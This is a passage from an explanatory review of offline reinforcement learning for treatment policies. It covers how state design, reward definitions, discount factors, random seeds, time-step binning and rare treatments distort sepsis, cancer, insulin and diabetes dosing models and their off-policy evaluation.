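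| Clinicians, four-hour steps | 74% | 7% | 51% | 13% | – |
| LSTM, four-hour steps | 29% | 14% | 32% | 32% | 2.6 |

### Contents of the state

Leaving past treatment out of the state changed the recommendations most. It raised the average recommended vasopressor dose 1.6 to 1.8 times and the average fluid dose 1.7 to 3.1 times. With this change, the LSTM version recommended a vasopressor at every step, which Lu and colleagues call an obviously harmful strategy.

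They suggest that the model can keep recommending fluid if its state omits earlier doses. Suppose two patients have the same low blood pressure, but one has received one litre of fluid and the other eight. A doctor will probably give more fluid to the first patient, who will probably benefit. The doctor will hold back from the second, who is in danger from fluid overload and may do badly anyway. Without the earlier doses, the model can't distinguish the two patients. It learns that patients who got fluid did better than similar patients who didn't, so it recommends fluid for both. An hour later, the state still lacks the running total, and the model recommends fluid again.

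Lu and colleagues examined three earlier deep Q-learning studies of sepsis, all of which had left out past treatment. Their only firm advice about settings is to include it.

Off-policy evaluation would not have caught the mistake. The GRU policy without past treatment was the most dangerous version, giving the maximum dose of both drugs most of the time. It also had by far the highest estimated value in the table, so a developer who chose by that value would have picked it. The values aren't strictly comparable, because the reward came from a mortality model that used each version's own summary of the patient.

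### Network type and time step

LSTM (long short-term memory) and GRU (gated recurrent unit) are two standard networks for compressing a patient's history into a fixed-length list of numbers. They perform about equally well on many tasks, and Lu and colleagues had no medical or statistical reason to prefer either. Yet switching from LSTM to GRU raised the share of steps at which the model recommended a vasopressor from 60% to 77%, while clinicians gave one at 16% of steps.

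The type of network also changed the effect of other settings. When the input left out past treatment, the LSTM policy mostly chose the second-highest vasopressor level, while the GRU policy mostly chose the highest. A study that varies one setting at a time from a single baseline can miss such interactions.

Lengthening the time step from one hour to four made the LSTM policy more aggressive. It recommended some vasopressor at 71% of steps instead of 60%. Part of that rise occurred because a longer window is more likely to contain a dose, and the clinicians' own share also rose, from 16% to 26%. The longer window is less likely to explain the change in fluids, because the policy's use of the top fluid level rose from 13% to 32% of steps while the clinicians' rose only from 10% to 13%. The paper's text reports a 40% increase in vasopressor use, which doesn't match its tables. Sun and Tang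 later studied the time step in detail.

### The reward

A model receives no penalty for anything that its reward leaves out. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) shows this effect in simulated early cancer trials, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. After each group of three patients, the policy decides whether to raise, keep or lower the dose for the next group.

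The reward was +1 for identifying the right dose at the end of the trial and −1 for a wrong answer, minus 0.05 for every patient who had a serious toxic reaction. The penalty for 40 toxic reactions therefore equaled the difference between a right and a wrong answer. When Yuan removed this small penalty, the share of patients who received a dose above the safe limit rose from about 18% to between 32% and 36%, compared with 27% to 29% under conventional trial designs, but the policy found the right dose about 60% of the time instead of 56%.

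Changing the batch size or the amount of random exploration affected overdosing much less than the penalty did. Across those settings, the share of overdosed patients was 15% to 18% with the penalty and 34% to 37% without it.

Lu and colleagues also changed the reward. In place of the hourly reward, they tried a single score based on one-year survival and on the SOFA score at the end of the stay. SOFA measures organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning worse failure. The reward was:

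- log(1 + (24 − SOFA) / C) for patients who survived a year
- log(1 + H / 8,760) for patients who died after H hours (a year has 8,760 hours)

The constant C sets how much the final SOFA score matters. With every value of C the team tried, high fluid doses became more common than under the hourly reward, and the recommendations varied more between restarts. With C = 100, the policy gave the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time.

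The longer horizon may not be the only cause. The team stopped training after 15,000 steps in this experiment, compared with 100,000 in the others, and chose between restarts by Q-value because WDR was not feasible. Unless the printed formula contains a misprint, the reward was also higher for a death at six months than for a full recovery. With C = 100, the formula gives log(1.24), or about 0.22, for a survivor with no organ failure and log(1.5), or about 0.41, for a patient who dies after six months.

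Newer algorithms are sensitive to the reward too. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) compared three common types of reward on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, using the conservative methods BCQ and IQL. An outcome reward depends only on survival, a process reward depends on changes in the patient's condition, and a mixed reward adds the two.

The team scored all the resulting policies by weighted importance sampling (WIS), using a separate reward written by a language model. For sepsis, the clinicians scored −54.5, the outcome-reward policy −45.3, the mixed-reward policy −17.7 and the process-reward policy −13.1. For dialysis, the outcome-reward policy scored slightly higher than the other two, but the intervals were wide and overlapped. No type of reward was best for every disease, and a different scoring reward might have changed the order.

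Xu and colleagues also found that policies tended to give higher doses when the reward included no penalty for treatment. They describe another danger in giving a bonus for every hour the patient is stable. If each stable hour earns 0.8 points, ten hours without any improvement earn 8, so the model is rewarded for keeping the patient's condition unchanged. If the reward is based on the change in condition instead, those ten hours earn about zero in total. The team's own reward is based on this change and subtracts points for each dose.

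The choice of reward can also determine whether a policy seems to beat clinicians. The stroke registry study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* compared three rewards using the same records and the same algorithm, CQL. With a standard reward based on disability after three months, the policy's estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.0069. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the advantage to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When the reward instead counted only how much better or worse patients did than their condition at admission predicted, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

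### A cancer-dosing reward that favoured withholding treatment

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a badly defined reward in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. They simulated men taking abiraterone for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy therefore pauses the drug once the tumour shrinks and restarts it when the tumour grows back.

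Each month, the policy uses PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, to decide whether to treat. Throughout, a safety rule requires giving the drug in the first month and whenever PSA is back at its pretreatment level. The policy earns one point for every month before the cancer progresses, up to 65 months.

The result depends on what counts as progression. In the main experiments, Xie and colleagues counted progression as soon as the tumour was 20% larger than before treatment, whether or not the patient was taking the drug. Under this definition, the learned policy averaged 50.35 months without progression, compared with 29.58 for the existing adaptive protocol and 15.81 for continuous treatment.

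They then tried a definition from a study of another prostate cancer treatment, in which a tumour progresses only if it grows while the patient is on the drug. Growth during a treatment break no longer lowered the reward. The team trained three policies with this reward, and all three averaged 53.79 months, as did a simple rule that withholds the drug whenever the safety rule allows.

The higher score didn't mean better care. The existing protocol's result rose from 29.58 to 52.60 months under the new definition, although its rules for pausing and restarting the drug had not changed. Only the forced restarts kept patients on treatment. Without them, a policy could have earned the full 65 points by never giving the drug.

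Off-policy evaluation can't reveal a faulty reward because it estimates that same reward, but a comparison with a crude rule can. Gottesman and colleagues also advise developers to involve clinicians in choosing the reward before training, and to ask them whether a short-term target such as normal vital signs will lead to better survival.

### Discount factor and training length

The discount factor γ can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a vasopressor dose gains 1 point now for better blood pressure and loses 2 points for a complication 12 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the total is 1 − 2 × 0.99¹², or about −0.77, so the model avoids the dose. With γ = 0.9, the total is about +0.44, so the model recommends it.

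The effect of the discount factor (γ) also depends on the length of the time step. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 in the last step of a three-day stay is discounted to about 84 with four-hour steps but to 49 with one-hour steps, because the stay has four times as many steps. Shortening the step without changing γ therefore makes the model give less weight to later outcomes.

Training length can have a similar effect. In fitted Q-iteration, a version of Q-learning that updates all recorded steps together, the first round learns only from the immediate reward. Each further round lets the model account for rewards one step later. If the only reward is for survival at the end, a model trained for four rounds has learned nothing from deaths that came more than four steps after a dose. But if training runs too long, the network can start to fit chance patterns in the records.

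Overtraining can also damage the part of the model that summarises the patient. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on sepsis by saving the same summarising network at two points in training, once when it was stable and once when it was overtrained. The team then trained BCQ policies on each version with identical settings. With the overtrained version, the WIS estimates were erratic and collapsed to almost zero.

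### Random seeds and equal scores

A random seed sets the network's starting values and the order of the training data. It has no medical meaning, so a reliable method should produce much the same policy with any seed. When Lu and colleagues retrained their baseline with different seeds, the share of hours for which it recommended no vasopressor ranged from 27% to 48%, and the share at the top vasopressor level ranged from 8% to 23%. Fluid recommendations varied less, with no fluid recommended for 61% to 75% of hours.

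The estimated values of these policies were nevertheless similar. This could mean that the exact dose makes little difference to these patients, or that the records contain too little information to separate a good policy from a harmful one. We can't tell which from the scores, so the choice between the policies is arbitrary, even though some patients would get a vasopressor under one seed and not another.

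Policies with nearly equal scores can also differ in how well they hold up when conditions change. In the prostate cancer simulator, three policies trained with the sound definition of progression, each from a different random seed, averaged 50.32, 50.33 and 50.40 months. Xie and colleagues then tested each policy against an adversary, a second program that learned to choose the tumour's growth and competition rates each month to make the policy fail. The averages dropped to 15.97, 14.87 and 21.53 months. Some of that spread may come from the adversaries, which the team had to train separately for each policy.

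An average over all patients can also hide which patients get which dose. Lu and colleagues split their test patients by SOFA score. Among the least ill, with scores below 5, the LSTM and GRU policies were five to seven times as likely as clinicians to give a vasopressor. Among the most ill, clinicians often gave the maximum dose of both drugs, but the policies rarely did. The policies overtreated mild cases and undertreated severe ones, and these errors partly cancel out in an average. The team suspects that the models did not properly account for how ill the patients were.

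Later studies have found that the random seed affects results with other algorithms too. Yuan trained a more recent type of network with five seeds, and its success rate at finding the right dose ranged from 53.8% to 58.1%, a wider range than chance variation in the test cases would explain. None of these newer studies repeats the full set of changes that Lu and colleagues made, so it is still unclear how far conservative methods reduce the problem for sepsis. Those methods also add settings, such as how strongly to penalise rare treatments.

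### Choosing settings without trying them on patients

Machine learning developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on held-out data. For a treatment policy, that would mean trying every version on patients. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) tested whether off-policy evaluation could replace those trials.

They used a simulator so they could calculate each policy's true value. The simulator describes a patient with sepsis by diabetes status, four vital signs and current treatments. At each step, the policy can switch antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation each on or off, which gives eight possible actions. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death.

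The team generated 10,000 simulated stays for training and another 10,000 for validation, with treatments chosen at random. They produced 96 candidate policies, one for each combination of two network depths, four network widths, two learning rates and six training lengths. They ranked the candidates with each evaluation method and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

The main measure was the rank correlation between estimated and true values. It is 1 if the method puts the policies in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true order.

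| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling (WIS) | 0.74 |
| Learned model of the patient | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust (WDR), using FQE | 0.64 |
| The policy's own Q-values | below 0.3 |

Scoring policies by their own Q-values takes the least computation, because training has already produced them, but these scores were nearly useless for ranking. Q-learning, unlike FQE, takes a maximum over estimated treatment values. This favours overestimated treatments, so the policies with the worst errors can get the highest scores.

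The stroke registry study found the same weakness on real records. Across about 450 training runs, the policies' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. Nobody knows the true values for those patients, so this only compares two estimates, but the gap is in the direction expected from the simulator results.

However, FQE takes a lot of computation. With the default horizon of 20 steps, it trains 20 networks one after another for each candidate, or 1,920 for all 96. WIS needs only one model of clinicians' behavior, however many candidates there are. Tang and Wiens therefore proposed using WIS to pick a shortlist and FQE to rank only the policies on it. With a shortlist of 24, FQE trains 480 networks, a quarter as many. The selected policy was about as good as the one FQE chose from the full set, and sometimes slightly better.

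The highest-ranked policy was often not the best, but the top five nearly always included the best policy or one almost as good, so it makes sense to carry several candidates forward to hazard tests and clinical review. Ranking the policies by their own Q-values was less reliable, and even the top ten often missed the good candidates.

These results probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because treatments in the data were assigned at random, so every action was well represented. Clinicians don't treat at random. When the team used validation data from a near-optimal policy with little variation, selection became slightly worse. The two-stage method also lost its advantage with only 500 validation stays, because the WIS estimates were too erratic to produce a good shortlist. In hospital data where the effective sample size is around two, the WIS stage could discard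 good policies almost at random.

The evaluation methods also have settings, such as how much to soften a policy for WIS or how many steps FQE looks ahead. Tang and Wiens found that common rules of thumb worked well in their simulator, but note that there is no effective way to choose these settings from data.

All 96 candidates shared the same reward and state, so off-policy evaluation can compare their network sizes and training lengths. It can't determine which reward is right, because scores under different rewards measure different things. It is also unreliable for choosing what the state should contain, since the GRU policy scored high even though its state left out past treatment. Choosing the reward and the state requires medical reasoning.

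### The optimism of picking a winner

Estimates of a policy's value contain error, so the candidate with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. Suppose 96 policies all have a true value of 0.30, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.55. Real candidates share training data, so their errors are partly correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

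In the sepsis results, the best restart had an estimated value about 30% higher than the average across restarts. The baseline averaged 2.9, and its best restart reached 3.8. The GRU policy without past treatment averaged 9.8, and its best restart reached 13. Reporting only the best restart makes the higher value look typical of the method.

Poor support makes this worse, because the policies with the fewest matching patients have the least precise estimates. Some of those estimates will be far too low and others far too high, and a search for the maximum selects the ones that are too high. Including a larger number of unusual policies in the search makes selecting an unsupported one more likely.

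Developers can remove the part of this bias that is due to chance by scoring the selected model on patients not used for training or selection. Komorowski and colleagues did this when they tested the AI Clinician on the Philips database. A new test set doesn't correct errors that affect both sets of records, such as a missing variable or a faulty reward.

### What a study should report

A study should list every setting it varied, the values it tried, the number of policies it trained and the rule it used to choose the final policy, because readers can't judge the effect of selection without knowing how many candidates there were. It should also list the settings it kept fixed. For example, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trained every policy with the same algorithm, network and hyperparameters, so that only the reward differed.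 The study should also describe its test set-up, because *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that conclusions about a policy changed with details such as whether treatment times were fixed or flexible.

Studies should report results for all seeds, including the doses each policy recommends as well as its score. They should break the doses down by severity of illness, because the average can look normal while mild cases get too much and severe cases too little. Yuan recommends reporting toxicity, overdoses and accuracy side by side, because the total reward combines them into one number and hides the trade-off between them.

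Lu and colleagues also suggest looking for situations where policies trained with different settings agree. If nearly all of them recommend a vasopressor for a certain kind of patient, clinicians can examine that recommendation, and epidemiologists can estimate its effect with simpler and more stable methods. Where the policies disagree, the recommendation depends on choices unrelated to the patient, and a cautious system would give no advice.

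Policies can still agree on an unsafe recommendation, because those that share a reward or a state can share its faults. The LSTM and GRU policies both recommended vasopressors far too readily for the least ill patients, and in the prostate cancer simulator the policies from all three seeds scored exactly the same as a rule that withholds treatment. Comparing policies is more informative when they differ in reward and state as well as seed.

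## Why does the choice of time step matter for safety?

Hospital records have no natural time step. A nurse may check a deteriorating patient every few minutes and a stable one every few hours, and doctors change doses as needed. Standard RL algorithms expect a state, a treatment and a reward at regular intervals, so developers usually divide each record into equal blocks of time and summarise each block as one entry, a process called *binning*.

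Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 converted their data to regular time intervals. Four hours was the most common interval, and the others ranged from ten minutes to six months. Of the remaining seven studies, three had data that were already regular, three treated unevenly spaced visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one modelled the actual gaps between visits.

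Long time steps are convenient because each is more likely to contain a reading of every variable. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used 24-hour steps partly to make its data more complete. The paper notes that steps this long may miss rapid deterioration, vasopressor increases and short-lived adverse events.

### What binning does to a patient's record

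Take an invented patient on an insulin infusion, whose blood glucose should stay between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L.

| Time | Glucose (mmol/L) | Insulin (units per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | average 7.0 | 2 |
| 12:45 | 14.0 | 2 |
| 13:00 | – | raised to 5 |
| 14:50 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 15:00 | – | stopped |
| 15:45 | 6.0 | 0 |

With four-hour bins, the three afternoon readings average 7.8, which is normal. The model sees neither the high reading nor the low one.

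The insulin ran at 2 units per hour for the first hour, 5 for the next two and 0 for the last, an average of 3 over the four hours. The nurse made two opposite decisions, a large increase and then a complete stop, but the binned record shows only one small increase, which nobody ordered.

Binning also swaps cause and effect. The model takes the patient's state from the block before the treatment, so its data show a glucose of 7.0, then a rise in insulin from 2 to 3 units, then a glucose of 7.8. High glucose actually prompted the extra insulin, but in this order the higher glucose looks like the result of the insulin.

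Developers could take the state and the treatment from the same block instead, but this causes *look-ahead bias*. The state would then include the reading of 3.4, which the extra insulin helped cause and which nobody at the bedside knew when choosing the dose. *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes the bias from binning as a form of confounding that can lead to harmful decisions.

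Frost and colleagues measured all three distortions in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin, and 2,049 in which a low reading was followed by a decrease or stop. Whenever the reading and the insulin change fell in the same bin, their order was reversed. This happened to more than 70% of pairs even with one-hour bins, and to more with wider bins. Averaging also hid many high and low readings, and many bins merged two or more insulin adjustments.

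The reversals are common because nurses respond quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. If a response comes 14 minutes after a reading taken at a random moment, both fall in the same one-hour bin about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour bin about 94% of the time. Shortening the step from four hours to one therefore leaves most of the reversals in place.

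### A simulated trial

To test how this affects treatment, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They divided 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes into 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. Each insulin decision applied for a random period between ten minutes and two hours.

A program trained inside the simulator played the part of the clinician and generated the records. The team deliberately used a version that had reached only 70–80% of its best performance, so that the new models had room to improve on it. They then prepared the same records in three ways:

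- The raw version kept every decision and how long it lasted.
- The interpolated version counted every ten minutes as a new decision, so an hour at one dose became six identical decisions.
- The binned versions averaged readings and doses over two or four hours.

IQL, CQL and behavioural cloning (which copies the clinician) were each trained 50 times on each version, with different random seeds. The reward depended on blood glucose. A level below 0.6 or above 33.3 mmol/L brought a large penalty and ended the 48-hour episode.

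When trained on raw data, IQL and CQL clearly beat the simulated clinician. Results were worse with interpolated data, and worsened further with two-hour and then four-hour bins. Every model trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than models trained on raw data. When behavioural cloning was trained on binned data, nearly every episode ended early because of an extreme glucose level.

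Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) was fairly accurate for IQL and CQL models trained on raw or interpolated data, but for models trained on binned data it predicted 1.5 to 3 times the returns they achieved. Some doses look good only because binning distorts the data, and an evaluation on binned records contains the same distortions. A developer relying on this evaluation could take a model to a clinical trial believing it is better than clinicians when it is worse.

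Interpolation avoids the averaging but misrepresents how often the model can change the dose. A model trained to decide every ten minutes may choose a dose that is harmful if it runs for two hours. Interpolated models also did worse than expected when they could decide every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors build up, because a two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate decisions, each of which could be wrong.

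The size of these effects may not carry over to hospitals. The simulated models received only glucose, insulin, carbohydrate intake and the time of day, so they had little else to make up for the detail lost in averaging. The gaps between decisions were random, whereas clinicians check sicker patients more often. The study also left out model-based methods, such as the AI Clinician, which first estimate how patients move between states.

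Another limit is that the team tested the binned models with decisions every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, never at a fixed interval of two or four hours. Part of the loss may therefore come from using a model at a different interval from the one it was trained on. A hospital that consulted a four-hour model exactly every four hours might see a smaller loss, although the model would still have learned from reversed and averaged records.

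### Comparing time steps on sepsis patients

Lu and colleagues found that longer time steps made one sepsis model recommend more aggressive doses. Sun and Tang later compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on MIMIC-III in a more controlled study.

Changing the time step normally also changes which patients are included and how large the doses are, because short stays drop out and a four-hour block contains more fluid than a one-hour block. Sun and Tang therefore used the same 18,377 stays for every time step and defined fluid levels by volume per hour. They trained all the policies with BCQ.

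They also tested policies on data with other time steps. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated each recommendation for four steps. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they assumed that its first recommendation applied for the whole four hours, because the binned data don't show how the patient changed within that time. This assumption removes much of the advantage of a short step, which is the chance to react to such changes.

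The table gives weighted importance sampling (WIS) scores for the more stable of two versions of BCQ, the one that used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour. A score of 100 would mean every patient survived, and the clinicians scored 94.1. The team selected a separate policy for each combination.

| Policy's time step | 1-hour test data | 2-hour test data | 4-hour test data | 8-hour test data |
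|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Effective sample size | 26–50 | 45–81 | 144–163 | 306–341 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies gave the best and most stable results overall. The evidence is modest, because the confidence intervals within each column overlap and the highest score in the table, 97.6, has the lowest effective sample size. The test set had roughly 2,760 stays, so only the eight-hour data meet the 10% rule of thumb for effective sample size. The other version of BCQ, which estimated clinicians' behaviour with a neural network, showed a different pattern and less stable results.

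Both studies give reasons to doubt the four-hour convention, but they don't support the same replacement. Sun and Tang favour shorter bins, while in the diabetes simulator even two-hour bins produced no model better than the simulated clinician. Sun and Tang also had to score their policies on binned records, and this kind of test greatly overestimated performance in the simulator, where the true results were known. Their scores therefore can't show that a one-hour policy would be safe. But nobody has repeated the simulator experiment for sepsis, where the right interval may differ from that for insulin.

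### The time step and the discount factor

Developers who shorten the time step but leave the discount factor γ alone also make the model look less far ahead. To keep the same weight per hour, the factor has to change with the step:

new γ = old γ^(new step / old step)

A discount factor of 0.99 per four-hour step is equivalent to 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.9975, per one-hour step. With this conversion, a reward of 100 for survival at the end of a three-day stay still counts as about 84 at the start. If the factor were left at 0.99 for one-hour steps, the reward would count as only about 49. For eight-hour steps, the equivalent factor is 0.99², or about 0.98.

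A discount factor means little unless the study also gives the time step. The OVISS study, which used RL to decide when to start the vasopressor vasopressin in septic shock, had one-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.99, and tested values from 0.90 to 0.99. At 0.90 per hour, a reward halves in value in under seven hours, and 100 points at the end of the third day count for less than 0.1. Yet *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, describes not only 0.99 but the whole tested range as heavily favouring long-term outcomes.

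The same issue complicates both comparisons of time steps. Sun and Tang trained every policy with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, so a survival reward at the end of an 80-hour record kept about 45% of its value for a one-hour policy and 91% for an eight-hour policy. Their results therefore combine the effect of the time step with the effect of giving later rewards less weight.

In the diabetes study, the discount factor γ was 0.99 per ten minutes for raw data and 0.99 per bin for binned data. A reward lost half its weight after 11.5 hours with raw data and after 11.5 days with four-hour bins. This difference probably doesn't explain why the binned models failed, since the final scores had no discounting and the binned models' slower discounting was closer to that. Repeating the comparison with the same discount rate per hour would settle the question.

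### Keeping the original timing

A *semi-Markov* model avoids fixed steps by recording how long each decision lasted. If a treatment ran for k units of time, the Q-learning update becomes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ ρ + γᵏ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state at the next real decision, and ρ is the discounted total of the rewards in between:

ρ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

Suppose the time unit is ten minutes, γ is 0.99, each unit with normal glucose earns 1 point, and the best treatment in the next state has a Q-value of 60. If glucose stays normal throughout a 20-minute dose, the target is 1.99 + 0.99² × 60, or about 60.8. If the dose runs for two hours, the target is 11.36 + 0.99¹² × 60, or about 64.5. The second target includes the points for two hours of normal glucose and discounts the next state's value by two hours.

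*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes by slowing blood clotting. The data covered 28,444 patients, whose clinic visits were between one day and three months apart. Filling in the gaps to get daily steps turned an average record of 27 visits over 605 days into about 605 apparent decisions. Nearly all of these were "maintain the dose", and an ordinary BCQ model learned to recommend that most of the time. The semi-Markov version of BCQ adjusted doses about as clinicians did, with a slight preference for increases. Adding the time to the patient's state did not work as a substitute, because it made the data too sparse for the model to learn from.

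Semi-Markov models still need some guesswork. Fatemi and colleagues had no clotting measurements between visits, so they assumed that values changed in a straight line. They used these estimates only for the reward, whereas the daily version also used them as patient states. The gaps between visits reflect clinicians' scheduling, so a hospital that changes how often it checks patients may need to test the model again.

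Researchers also need data with the original timing, since the standard sepsis datasets are already binned. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) provides such a dataset, built from MIMIC-IV, with 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients. Each state lists up to 400 past events, such as laboratory results and drug doses, with the time of each.

Records show when someone changed a dose but not when someone considered a change and decided against it. Frost and Harris therefore count every glucose check as a decision. They look at the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the check to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next check, and label the decision as maintain, stop or change. A nurse who adjusts the rate 40 minutes after a check may appear to have left it alone. Frost and Harris also exclude changes of more than 5.5 units per hour to keep models within a safer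 range, so the labelled decisions can't show what happens after a larger change.

IQL and CQL were each trained on these data in two ways. The ordinary version used a discount factor of 0.95 per decision, regardless of the time between decisions. The semi-Markov version used a factor of 0.999 per minute, which comes to about 0.985 for a 15-minute gap and 0.79 for a four-hour gap. The two versions learned different policies from the same records, and semi-Markov IQL had the highest estimated return.

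All the IQL and CQL policies scored above the clinicians, but only on FQE, which can be wrong about treatments that clinicians rarely gave. The data also come from a single American hospital and leave out what staff noticed at the bedside. Keeping the original timing removes the errors caused by binning, but a policy trained this way still needs checks for missing information and rare treatments.

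## What goes wrong when treatments or patients are rare in the training data?

Hospital records contain thousands of examples of common treatments given to typical patients, but very few of rare treatments or unusual patients. A rare treatment can look far better than it is, because a handful of lucky outcomes can give it the highest Q-value. For a kind of patient the hospital seldom saw, the model has to extrapolate from other patients. A policy's average score can hide both problems.

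### Why rare treatments look better than they are

Suppose five rare treatments are available in some state, and the return is +1 for survival and −1 for death. All five have a true value of 0, meaning that half of the patients survive. The records contain about four patients for each treatment, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The errors average out to zero across the estimates, but the model picks the treatment with the highest estimate, which is about 0.58 on average. This corresponds to a survival rate of 79%, when the true rate is 50%.

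With 400 patients per treatment, the standard error would be 0.05 and the highest estimate would average only about 0.06. Picking the highest estimate therefore favours rare treatments. Suppose the state also has a common treatment with a true value of 0.3 (65% survival) and an accurate estimate. About four times in five, at least one of the five rare treatments will have a higher estimate, and the model will then recommend a rare treatment with a lower survival rate.

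The error spreads because the Q-learning update takes the same maximum. A state one step earlier inherits 0.99 × 0.58, or about 0.57, even if the treatment linking the two states is common and well recorded. If the earlier state has five rare treatments of its own, with new errors of the same size, its highest estimate averages about 0.57 + 0.58 = 1.15, which exceeds the best possible return of 1. A neural network can output such a value, although an average of recorded outcomes could not. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) describes the result as permanent overestimation, because an offline model never collects the new data that would correct it.

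### How unequal the records are

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) measured how unevenly doctors chose treatments in two datasets. One covered 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. Doctors had 13 options at each visit, such as keeping the current doses or adding a drug from one of ten classes. They chose the most common option, no change, at 64.0% of visits and the rarest at 0.01% (about 130 visits), a ratio of 6,400 to 1. In the MIMIC-III sepsis data, the most common dose combination accounted for 27.1% of decisions and the rarest for 1.9%, a ratio of about 14 to 1. These are shares across all patients, and the imbalance within a single patient state can be much greater.

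The team then trained a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a popular algorithm, on the diabetes records. DDQN uses one network to choose the next treatment and an older copy of that network to estimate the treatment's value, which helps reduce overestimation. But both networks learn from the same records, so both have too little data on the same treatments. The DDQN policy agreed with the doctors at only 1.5% of visits, versus 62.5% for a policy trained with the conservative method CQL.

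DDQN also broke safety rules more often than CQL, such as the rule against starting metformin in patients with severely reduced kidney function. The team checked four rules, and DDQN broke them at 6% to 12% of the visits where they applied, compared with about 1% or less for CQL. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) still scored DDQN above the doctors, at −3.1 against −6.7. DDQN agreed with the doctors so rarely that hardly any patients' full treatment histories can have matched its policy.

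Avoiding rare treatments can cause the opposite error, because the most common treatment isn't always a good one. The Singapore doctors made no change at 51% of the visits where long-term blood sugar was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that some doctors lacked the time or expertise to step up treatment. CQL reproduced this pattern, recommending a step up at 38% of these visits, slightly less often than the doctors did.

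To counter this, the team resampled the training data so that every option appeared equally often, which meant repeating visits with the rarest option about 776 times each. CQL then recommended stepping up treatment at 76% of the visits above target and got a higher WIS score. But violations of the rule against starting sulphonylureas, another class of diabetes drug, in patients over 70 rose from 1.3% to 6.9% of the relevant visits. Repeating a visit gives it more influence on the model but adds no new patients, and so no new evidence about rare treatments.

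### How much the gaps matter

Evaluators can calculate how much a result depends on gaps in the records, even though they can't fill those gaps. In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, the software has to use made-up results for most pairs of patient state and treatment. Alif and colleagues calculated the full range of survival rates that each policy could have, given the pairs with enough data.

The lower bound is the policy's value if every rare treatment kills the patient. The true value can't be lower, because no outcome in this benchmark is worse than death. The upper bound is the policy's value if every rare treatment leads to survival. It equals the lower bound plus the chance that the policy uses at least one rare treatment during a stay. For the clinicians' policy, the upper bound is 0.416 + 0.476, or 0.892.

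These ranges are often too wide to be useful, so the team also considered an assumption they call *no hidden benefit*. It holds if giving a rare treatment once, and then following the policy, is no better for the patient than the average of the common treatments in that state. Under this assumption, the benchmark's default method of filling the gaps gives the upper bound, which drops to 0.782 for the clinicians.

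| Policy | Chance of a rare treatment during a stay | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, common treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, all treatments allowed | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| CQL, all treatments allowed | 4% | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
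| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random doses | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy is better than another, whatever the missing outcomes are, if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The best policy in the table therefore beats unrestricted BCQ without any assumption about those outcomes, since its lower bound is 0.875 and BCQ's upper bound is 0.838. The restricted version of BCQ beats the unrestricted one only if rare treatments have no hidden benefit. None of the 19 policies in this part of the study could be shown to beat the clinicians, or even random doses, without that assumption.

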